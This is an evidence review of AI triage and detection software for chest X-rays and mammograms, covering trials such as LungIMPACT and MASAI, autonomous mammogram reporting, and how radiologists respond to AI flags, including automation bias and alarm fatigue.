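The reports came 13 hours sooner, which is about 1% of the time to diagnosis. Even if diagnosis had also come 13 hours sooner, the trial could not have detected the change, because Woznitza and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference of ten days. The interval is compatible with a diagnosis roughly a week earlier or a week later. The actual saving in reporting time may also be less than 13 hours. Reports took longer than a day, so X-rays from both kinds of day were probably waiting at the same time, and moving some forward would have delayed the others.

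Most of a patient's wait comes after the X-ray report. In NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza lists the steps that follow, including telling the patient, booking the CT and finding a clinic slot. English guidance recommends a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 241 patients with AI prioritisation and 236 without it had a CT within that time.

A more favourable result in the paper's tables is that 3.4% of patients (1,452 of 42,833) had a CT within 14 days with prioritisation, compared with 3.0% (1,314 of 44,112) without. The paper does not test this difference. It compares only how long these patients waited, which was a median of 8 days in both groups. The difference of 4 per 1,000 is statistically significant in a simple test, but that test ignores the randomisation by day and the comparison was not planned, so the difference may be due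 to chance. Time to diagnosis showed no matching improvement.

An earlier trial, which did not use AI, shows that faster reports can shorten the time to diagnosis if the next step follows at once. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers (the staff who take X-rays, some of whom also train to report them) reported the X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although only 49 patients had cancer.

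Before-and-after studies of AI are hard to interpret when a hospital makes other changes too. After one Scottish hospital service introduced AI, its mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process. SHTG, which assesses health technologies for Scotland's NHS, called the evidence on time to treatment inconclusive and found that the new process cost more (SHTG, 2024).

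The trial also shows that radiologists may not report an abnormality even when the software flags the X-ray. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software classed as abnormal but that was reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was both classed and reported as abnormal. Some of the normal reports may have been reasonable, since the software may have flagged something other than the cancer. But the staff could see the software's marks, which a US triage tool may not show.

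The abstract's figure for how often the software was right in such disagreements is too high. According to the abstract, expert review found something to act on in 6,750 of 28,261 X-rays (24%), but both numbers include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. In the paper's breakdown, reviewers found something to act on in 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays they reviewed (19%).

LungIMPACT provides little evidence of how US tools perform in emergencies. The US triage version of qXR flags pneumothorax and fluid, not suspected cancer. A doctor can treat a pneumothorax at the bedside within minutes of finding it, so an earlier report might make more difference than it does for suspected cancer. LungIMPACT's result is more relevant to outpatients, whose next step is usually an appointment.

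### RADICAL

RADICAL, a trial in Glasgow, also tested qXR for prioritising suspected lung cancer. Groups of hospitals adopted the software at different times, as in the Houston stroke trial. The main outcome is the time until someone decides whether to recommend a CT, according to the registration in Veeva's *radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*. *The RADICAL Study*, from the University of Glasgow, reports 87,000 X-rays from nine hospitals and says most of the papers are still in preparation. The effect on decision time appears to be unpublished.

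The published accuracy results suggest that the choice of settings matters a great deal. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026) compared qXR with a panel of radiologists who judged which X-rays should raise an urgent suspicion of cancer. Radiologists and Qure.ai first chose five of the software's outputs that seemed relevant, such as "mass" and "nodule", and Qure.ai set the thresholds. With these settings, the software flagged only 43% to 50% of the suspicious X-rays, depending on the dataset. If the hospitals in the trial used the same settings, about half of the suspicious X-rays were not prioritized.

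Duncan and colleagues then used a statistical model to select four outputs, including "tuberculosis", which few doctors would have picked as a sign of cancer. This raised the AUC on the test set from 0.68 to 0.87. They also set a threshold that flagged 15% of the X-rays in the training data. The same threshold flagged 26% of the X-rays in another set from the same health service, mostly of inpatients. A hospital that can prioritize only a fixed number of X-rays would have to set the threshold using X-rays from its own patients.

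*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study of Annalise's chest X-ray tool in Greater Manchester, reports much better results, with a sensitivity of 95.9% and an estimated specificity of 79.1%. But all 1,282 cancer patients in the study had a visible abnormality on the X-ray, so it left out the cancers that are hardest to find. The software ran in the background without affecting care.

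### Korean trials of help with reading

The Korean trials tested software that helps doctors to interpret an X-ray, with no change to the reading order. The results differ by setting.

In *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Hwang, Goo and colleagues randomised emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms to have their chest X-rays read with or without AI software. Trainee radiologists found about two thirds of the patients with acute chest disease in each group.

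Outpatient results were better. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial at several centres, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Solution for Chest Radiographs in Respiratory Outpatient Clinics*. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Physicians Achieve Higher Diagnostic Accuracy in Interpreting Chest X-Rays* (2024) describes what appears to be the same trial, in which non-radiologist doctors detected abnormal lung findings more accurately with the software. These doctors probably had more room to improve than radiologists.

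In a third trial, conducted at health checks, radiologists using the software found lung nodules that needed follow-up in 31 of 5,238 people, compared with 13 of 5,238 without it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*. They detected a malignant nodule in eight people when using the software and in none without it. The trial measured detection, so it cannot show whether these eight people will live longer.

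A US triage clearance would not cover any of these uses. The health-check result supports detection software, so makers of triage tools cannot fairly cite it as evidence for their products. A trial in Taiwan may come closer to the emergencies that US tools target. In a published protocol, Tsai, Chu and colleagues (2025) plan to randomise groups of emergency and critical care patients to test software that looks for pneumothorax and misplaced breathing and feeding tubes.

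### Foundation models and draft reports

Newer products do more of the X-ray reading. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for Chest XRay, which marks nodules, consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities around the lung such as pneumothorax. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as detection software built on a foundation model. DeepHealth expects this shared model to make it quicker to add new findings. The clearance does not cover triage, and *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) mentions no trial in patients.

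Other companies are developing software that drafts the report for a radiologist to correct. In June, Imaging Technology News reported that the FDA had given a breakthrough designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software in November.

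If drafts make reading much faster, hospitals may need triage less. In the earlier queueing example, with 8 scans arriving an hour, halving the reading time from six minutes to three would cut the average wait from 24 minutes to 2, for both flagged and unflagged scans. This assumes the hospital does not give its radiologists more scans. The likely gain is also uncertain. Harrison.ai reports a 49% reduction in reporting time from a pilot study, while Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a study in which reading times fell by about a quarter with another product.

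The FDA can grant a breakthrough designation while a device is still in development, if the device could reasonably be expected to improve the treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly disabling condition, so the designation is not evidence of speed or benefit. The maker gets more contact with FDA staff and a priority review, but still needs clearance or approval before it can sell the device. Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), notes that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation. It also reports that the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist missed when working alone, but does not report how often the drafts described an abnormality that was not there.

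## What is the evidence for triage of mammograms?

Triage of mammograms means two different things. In the United States, an FDA-cleared triage tool flags suspicious mammograms so that radiologists read them sooner. In European trials, software scores each mammogram, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists read it. A large Swedish trial found that the European method detects more cancers with far fewer readings. There is much less evidence for US-style flags. In small studies, women had follow-up tests days or weeks sooner because of the flags, but none of these studies measured whether the women lived longer or needed less treatment.

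### Why the European results carry over poorly

Cleared triage tools for mammograms, under the product code QFM, include cmTriage and DeepHealth's Saige-Q, which was cleared in April 2021 according to 510k Database's *K203517 Saige-Q*. cmTriage analyses only two-dimensional mammograms, while Saige-Q also handles tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. Innolitics lists an AUC of 0.966 for Saige-Q on two-dimensional images and 0.985 on tomosynthesis. A radiologist still reads every exam with either tool. This is explicit in the indications for cmTriage, which Innolitics reproduces.

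In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can save work by picking out the low-risk mammograms that need only one reader. In the Swedish trial, about 7% of mammograms scored high enough to go to two radiologists, and the number of readings fell by 44%. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a hospital that adopted the same rule would increase its number of readings by about 7%.

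The two systems also recall women for more tests at different rates. The recall rate was 1.9% with ordinary double reading in the Swedish trial, but 12.8% at a San Francisco hospital in a 2026 study. Software that barely changed the recall rate in Sweden could have a different effect on radiologists whose rate is already several times as high.

### One flagged woman in 26 has cancer

Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, and that a tool has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%, close to cmTriage's test results. Among 10,000 women, the tool would raise:

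- true flags: 50 × 0.87 = 43.5
- false flags: 9,950 × 0.11 ≈ 1,095

The PPV is 43.5 ÷ 1,138, or about 4%. One flagged woman in 26 has cancer, compared with about one in 1,360 unflagged women. A 4% PPV would be far too low for a diagnosis, but it can be useful for deciding whose mammogram to read before she leaves. If a centre has time to read one mammogram in nine immediately, choosing the flagged ones would include 87% of the women with cancer.

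### Same-day tests

Most US radiologists read screening mammograms in batches after the women have left, according to *Risk-Stratified Screening*, a simulation study of clinic schedules. A woman whose mammogram looks abnormal has to return for further images and sometimes again for a biopsy. If triage software flags a mammogram and a radiologist reads it immediately, the woman can have the further images during the same visit, provided the clinic has a free machine, technologist and radiologist.

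Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence*, tested AI triage in a randomised study that enrolled 1,000 women and analysed 855. In the control group, women who needed further images waited an average of 25.6 days for them, and those who needed a biopsy waited 55.9 days for a diagnosis. With AI prioritisation, these waits were 6.4 and 16.8 days shorter on average. The size of the 6.4-day reduction is uncertain, because its lower confidence limit was only 0.3 days.

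Friedewald and colleagues also report that the software prioritised every woman later found to have cancer. The later San Francisco study reports only three cancers among the 131 women prioritised, which is too few to estimate reliably how many cancers the software would miss. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 14% of women, but it flagged 29% in use, so about twice as many mammograms as planned had to be read on the spot.

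The San Francisco study, *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026), took place at a public hospital where 92% of patients have publicly funded insurance or none. It used Mirai, a free model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, and aimed to flag the 10% of women at highest risk. On one or two days a week, flagged women could have their mammograms read immediately. Flagged women who came on other days served as controls.

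| Median time from mammogram to | Immediate reading | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 13 minutes | 192 minutes |
| Further images, if needed | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| Biopsy, if needed | 20 days | 59 days |

The controls' reports were typically ready in about three hours, but their further images came a month later, so almost all the delay was in arranging the second visit. Some reports took until the next day, which raised the mean to 15 hours. Moving flagged mammograms up the list could therefore have saved these women at most 15 hours on average, out of a wait of several weeks. Most of the time saved came from doing the further tests before women went home.

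Radiologists also called back more of the women with immediate readings for further tests (31%, compared with 21.5% of the controls). Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may ask for further images more readily when they know that a woman is at high risk and still on site. The groups may also have differed, since the researchers chose the days for immediate readings by staff availability instead of at random.

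Mirai flagged 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found, so the other eight women with cancer could not get a faster work-up. They probably waited no longer than usual, because times for unflagged women were similar on the chosen days and the other days. The study followed women for as little as three months, which is too short to find most of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. It also did not measure anxiety, although 87% of the women flagged on the chosen days accepted the offer.

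A cleared tool's effect on the reading list is harder to judge. Radiology Business describes a report by Tartar and colleagues from a centre in Southern California. Average turnaround there fell from 9.6 days in 2019 to 3.9 days two years after the centre installed software that sorts and marks mammograms. For women whom radiologists called back, it fell from 9.4 days to 4.7. If sorting had caused the improvement, turnaround should have fallen more for these women than the average, but it fell less. Something else probably explains much of the fall, perhaps a change in staffing or in the number of women screened during the pandemic.

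### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest study of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The trial randomised 105,934 women, most aged 40 to 74, at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

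In the other group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious places on the image, which radiologists were supposed to display only after looking at the image themselves. Radiologists were told to call back women whose mammograms were among the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of these women.

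| Result | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women called back | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

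The software helped radiologists find 76 more cancers with almost no extra false positives. The number of readings fell by 44%, but working hours may not have fallen as much, because a radiologist may spend longer on a mammogram with marks to check.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. Dropping the second reader for 93% of women could hardly have increased detection by itself. Radiologists probably found the extra cancers because of the marks and because they looked more carefully at mammograms with high scores. The 29% increase in detection is therefore not evidence for a US-style flag, which comes without marks.

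Hernström and colleagues note further limits. The trial tested one program on images from one model of mammography machine and did not record race or ethnicity. Most of the radiologists read more than 5,000 screening exams a year.

### Cancers found between screens

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one, often because the woman has felt a lump. These cancers tend to be more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been detected on the previous mammogram.

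The number of interval cancers is a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers found at screening. An extra cancer found at screening may be one that would have caused a lump within a year, one that the next screen would have found in good time, or one that would never have caused any harm. Finding it prevents an interval cancer only in the first case. If all the extra cancers were harmless, the detection rate would rise but the number of interval cancers would not change.

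Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report MASAI's two-year interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that a programme can drop most second readings without increasing interval cancers. It does not establish that AI prevents them, although ecancer's article presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI. A trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small.

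Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. However, the trial calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Finding harmless cancers would also raise this figure, because they add to both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. She then has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy and years of drugs, without any benefit. No test can identify which women were overdiagnosed, so researchers have to estimate how often it happens by comparing groups.

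In MASAI, the total for each group is the number of cancers found at screening plus the number of interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Among the invasive cancers, luminal A usually has the best outlook.

| Cancers found at screening or in the next two years | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| All | 420 | 355 |
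| In situ | 75 | 49 |
| Invasive, more aggressive than luminal A | 141 | 136 |
| Other invasive, mostly luminal A | 204 | 170 |
| Larger than 20 mm (any invasive type) | 82 | 96 |

The most encouraging result is for the more aggressive cancers. Both groups had almost the same number, but radiologists found 98 of 141 at screening in the AI group and 77 of 136 in the control group. This is the pattern to expect if AI brings forward the diagnosis of dangerous cancers. The AI group also had fewer large cancers, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

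The AI group had 65 more cancers, and 60 of these were in situ or of the less aggressive invasive types. Some are probably slow-growing cancers that the control group's next screen will find. Others may be overdiagnosed. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, AI would cause about 1.2 unnecessary diagnoses per 1,000 women in one round of screening, but the true figure is probably much lower. Hernström and colleagues point out that each group had only three cases of low-grade in situ cancer, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. Of the 21 extra cases of in situ cancer in the milk ducts, 12 were high-grade, and these are likely to become invasive.

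Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, reports a British estimate that 3.7% of the cancers found at ordinary screening are overdiagnosed. The rate may differ for the extra cancers that AI finds, because those are the ones radiologists tend to miss.

The next screening round will help show whether AI found the same cancers earlier or led to overdiagnosis. If the control group then has about 65 more cancers than the AI group, AI found the same cancers earlier. If the AI group still has more cancers in total after several rounds, at least part of the excess is overdiagnosis. This comparison works only if both groups have the same kind of screening from the next round on.

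A trial would have to be enormous to show directly that AI reduces deaths. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 screened women die of breast cancer within ten years, and that AI could reduce this by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need to follow about 500,000 women in each group for ten years. The software would be long out of date by then. A fall in large or widespread cancers at later screening rounds would be quicker to measure and fairly persuasive, because the stage of a breast cancer strongly affects survival.

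### PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD

The results of two other large European studies are consistent with MASAI's, but neither study randomised the women. PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, radiologists used software from the Berlin company Vara for 260,739 of the women. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and the recall rate was slightly lower with the software.

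Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the software. If they used it more often for mammograms that already looked suspicious, the AI group would contain more cancers even if the software had no effect on detection. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Vara funded the study, as MedTech Dive notes, whereas the Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies funded MASAI.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a paired study of 55,581 women in Sweden, two radiologists and an AI program assessed each mammogram, and the researchers compared the cancers that different combinations of readers would have found. One radiologist plus AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, an increase of about 4%. The paired design is efficient for measuring detection because comparing readers on the same images removes any difference between groups of women. But since every woman had the benefit of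 all three readers, the study has no separate AI group in which to count interval cancers.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection rose more in MASAI than in ScreenTrustCAD because radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's scores and marks while reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists saw the AI's findings only at a later meeting about suspicious cases. The two studies also used different software, so this explanation remains a guess.

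### PRISM and EDITH

The PRISM trial should show how much AI helps in US screening, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes it as the country's first large randomised trial of AI in breast screening. The trial tests Transpara, the program used in MASAI, at centres in five states. DecenTrialz's *A trial comparing screening mammography with and without assistance from artificial intelligence* lists an October 2025 start, a target of 400,000 patients and a planned end in March 2030. Sites were still recruiting in mid-2026.

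The PRISM trial compares cancer detection and recall rates with and without the software's help. Diana Miglioretti, one of the trial's leaders, calls AI a possible "co-pilot in reading mammography", according to UC Davis Health. The trial will therefore provide evidence about detection and diagnosis software, but much less about flags that only change the reading order.

The UK trial, EDITH, is larger. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres and lists the trial as recruiting. According to the University of Warwick, which runs the trial unit, EDITH has three groups, and a human expert will read every image in each. The main outcomes are cancer detection and the recall rate. The researchers will then follow the women for four more years to see who develops cancer.

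If EDITH's groups are equal in size, each will have about 220,000 women, four times as many as each group in MASAI. The UK also invites women for screening only every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. EDITH therefore has a much better chance of showing whether AI reduces interval cancers, although the answer is unlikely before the 2030s.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

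According to Vara, about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so software that could safely report some of them without a radiologist would save far more work than dropping a second reader. But if the software missed a cancer in one of those mammograms, nobody would see it.

A Norwegian study, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, used 99,489 stored exams to estimate the trade-off between radiologists' workload and missed cancers. If software had reported the exams with scores of 1 to 5 as normal, radiologists would have had 55% fewer exams to read. The software would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers that radiologists found, or 2.2%. Including scores of 6 and 7 would have reduced the number of exams to read by 71%, and the software would have missed 21 of the cancers. These numbers are small compared with the number of cancers that radiologists already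 miss, and the loss might be worth accepting if radiologists used the time saved to read the other exams more carefully.

In a prospective study of a similar approach, published in March 2026, radiologists read only about a third of the exams (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Detection rose by 15%, but so did the recall rate, so the programme would have called back more women.

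On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a CE certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must still read all remaining exams. Vara's press release, reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), describes the certification as the world's first of its kind for breast AI. Each country's guidelines determine whether its screening programme may use the software this way, and Vara does not expect immediate adoption. A notified body, one of the private organisations that assess devices for the EU market, issued the certificate. The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which one.

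Vara's press release calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence for the certificate. But the software in PRAIM supported radiologists who read every mammogram, so the study could not show what happens to women when no radiologist reads their mammograms.

Vara relies heavily on a monitoring system that tracks equipment, detection rates and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if any of these move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden failure, such as a new machine whose images the software misreads. It would be much less likely to catch the problem if the software steadily missed a small number of cancers. In the Norwegian example, the missed cancers would lower the total from 688 to 673, while chance could move it by about 50 in either direction. Most of the missed cancers would be found only when women developed symptoms or returned for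 their next screen.

In the United States, a triage clearance does not permit autonomous reporting, because the regulation requires the device to leave every scan in the queue. Federal mammography rules also require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images. If Vara's claim to be first is correct, the FDA had not authorised any software to report screening mammograms autonomously by September 2026. In 2018, however, it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. A maker of mammography software could try the same route, but it would need evidence about the women whose scans no radiologist would read.

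## How do clinicians respond to a flag, or to its absence?

In April 2022 the FDA warned health care providers in a letter that using stroke-alert tools for diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death. Evidence from real-world use had suggested that some providers did not know the tools were only for triage. In July 2023 the FDA added the accuracy study by Kunst and colleagues to the letter but left its recommendations unchanged. The letter includes no figures on how often doctors misuse the tools.

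The problem extends beyond stroke. The FDA assumes that a miss leaves usual care unchanged, but this is true only if doctors read unflagged scans as carefully as they did before they had the tool. Experiments with mammography software suggest that they may not, though the largest study of a triage tool in use found no clear decline. No published study appears to have tested the assumption directly.

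### From alert to diagnosis

ContaCT sends the specialist a preview of the scan along with the alert. According to the indications reproduced by Innolitics, the preview is compressed and for information only, and the specialist must view the uncompressed images on a diagnostic viewer before making decisions about care. However, a specialist on call at home may have only a phone and be tempted to diagnose from the preview.

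In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the radiologist Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance may come from stroke teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with little time.

An experiment in pathology gives this idea some support. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Estimating a percentage is very different from looking for a blocked artery, so the result is only weak evidence about stroke teams.

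### Trusting a wrong flag

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw a rating, supposedly from an AI system, next to each mammogram. These ratings were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

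| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists saw a suggestion in both cases, so the gap includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

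False AI marks can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

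A triage flag should mislead radiologists less than a rating or a mark, because it gives them nothing specific to agree with. It could still lead them to call a doubtful case positive, which might explain why radiologists in the study by Savage and colleagues had slightly lower specificity with a triage tool for bleeding than without it.

The best evidence from practice comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. They studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots at eight sites of a health system that introduced an FDA-cleared triage tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool moved flagged scans up the worklist and also showed radiologists a preview with a heat map.

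Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them (automation bias). Someone would have to check the flagged scans independently to find out which. The share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot was almost the same before and after the tool arrived (10.1% and 10.3%), so there is no sign of a large rise in false diagnoses.

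### Relaxing over an unflagged scan

The most worrying result comes from an eye-tracking experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

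The readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second on these mammograms (0.44 compared with 0.47), but this difference can hardly explain so many extra misses. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Lunit's software is a detection aid, but a mammogram without marks is much like a scan without a flag, since the software has found nothing in either case. This result therefore applies to triage better than the results on wrong ratings do. But the researchers chose the mammograms so that the software missed about a third of the cancers, and only ten readers took part, so the experiment cannot show how many patients would be affected in practice.

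The lung clot study is more reassuring. About 15% of the clots radiologists reported were on scans the tool had not flagged. This is better evidence of how carefully they read than their 97% agreement with the tool on unflagged scans, since most of those scans had no clot. Averaged over all radiologists, the rate at which they found clots on unflagged scans changed little over five years, but the median radiologist's rate fell sharply. That drop could mean less careful reading or a more accurate tool.

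This was a weak test of the FDA's assumption, however, because the alerts came late. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. Radiologists therefore usually started reading without knowing whether the tool would flag the scan, and the tool seldom did any triage.

In the study by Savage and colleagues, radiologists' sensitivity for bleeding was 98.9% with the triage tool and 98.6% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*. An overall figure like this could easily hide a problem with unflagged scans. Suppose the software misses one bleed in ten, and radiologists become ten percentage points worse at finding those bleeds:

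fall in overall sensitivity = 0.10 × 10 = 1 percentage point

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an FDA-cleared tool for detecting intracranial bleeding. Only four agreed that they scrutinised a scan less thoroughly when the AI marked it negative. Others may have done so without noticing, or may not have wanted to admit it.

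### Ignoring flags after many false alarms

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which is called alarm fatigue. Only 12 of the 65 radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the time spent checking them outweighed the tool's benefits. Just two trusted the tool when it conflicted with their own first impression, and one respondent asked for AI to be removed completely.

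The survey measured opinions, so it does not show whether anyone ignored a correct flag. In the lung clot study, radiologists rejected fewer flags over time, the opposite of what alarm fatigue would cause. But they confirmed about 84% of those flags, so they saw few false alarms. Radiologists might react very differently to a tool with a PPV of 16%. No published study appears to have measured whether radiologists respond less to true triage flags as false ones accumulate.

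*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* found that ignoring correct AI predictions hurt participants' performance more than accepting wrong ones. The 125 participants judged whether patients had bleeding in the brain, with no AI, with a plain AI prediction, or with a prediction and marks on the image. The marks made them ignore fewer correct predictions. Their mean age was 28.5, so few could have been experienced radiologists. The plain prediction is close to a triage flag, though. US rules do not let a triage tool add the marks.

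### Stopping the search too early

A radiologist who has found one abnormality may stop looking and miss another. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* lists this effect, known as satisfaction of search, among the causes of diagnostic errors. For example, a radiologist might find the bleed that a triage tool flagged on a head CT and overlook a skull fracture.

No published study appears to have tested whether triage flags make this more likely. The nearest evidence is an eye-tracking study of mammogram reading by Gommers and colleagues. Radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Hall (2025) reports that the study had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that sensitivity and specificity did not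 change. Neither measure shows whether radiologists missed a second abnormality. Unlike the AI support in that study, a triage flag doesn't mark a location, so the radiologist has to search at least until they find the suspected abnormality.

### Uneven gains from AI help

Even accurate advice may not make radiologists more accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. They became more accurate when the AI's estimate was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

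Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight compared with their own judgement, and wrongly treated it as independent evidence when both were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow raises both the radiologist's suspicion and the AI's score, the radiologist may count the shadow twice. A triage flag could lead to the same mistake. The flag also doesn't show how uncertain the AI is, because a scan just over the threshold gets the same flag as an obvious case.

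Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Some improved with AI and others got worse. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more. Dratsch and colleagues did find that experience offered some protection, but they measured the response to wrong advice, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all advice. In the lung clot study, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, again with no clear link to experience.

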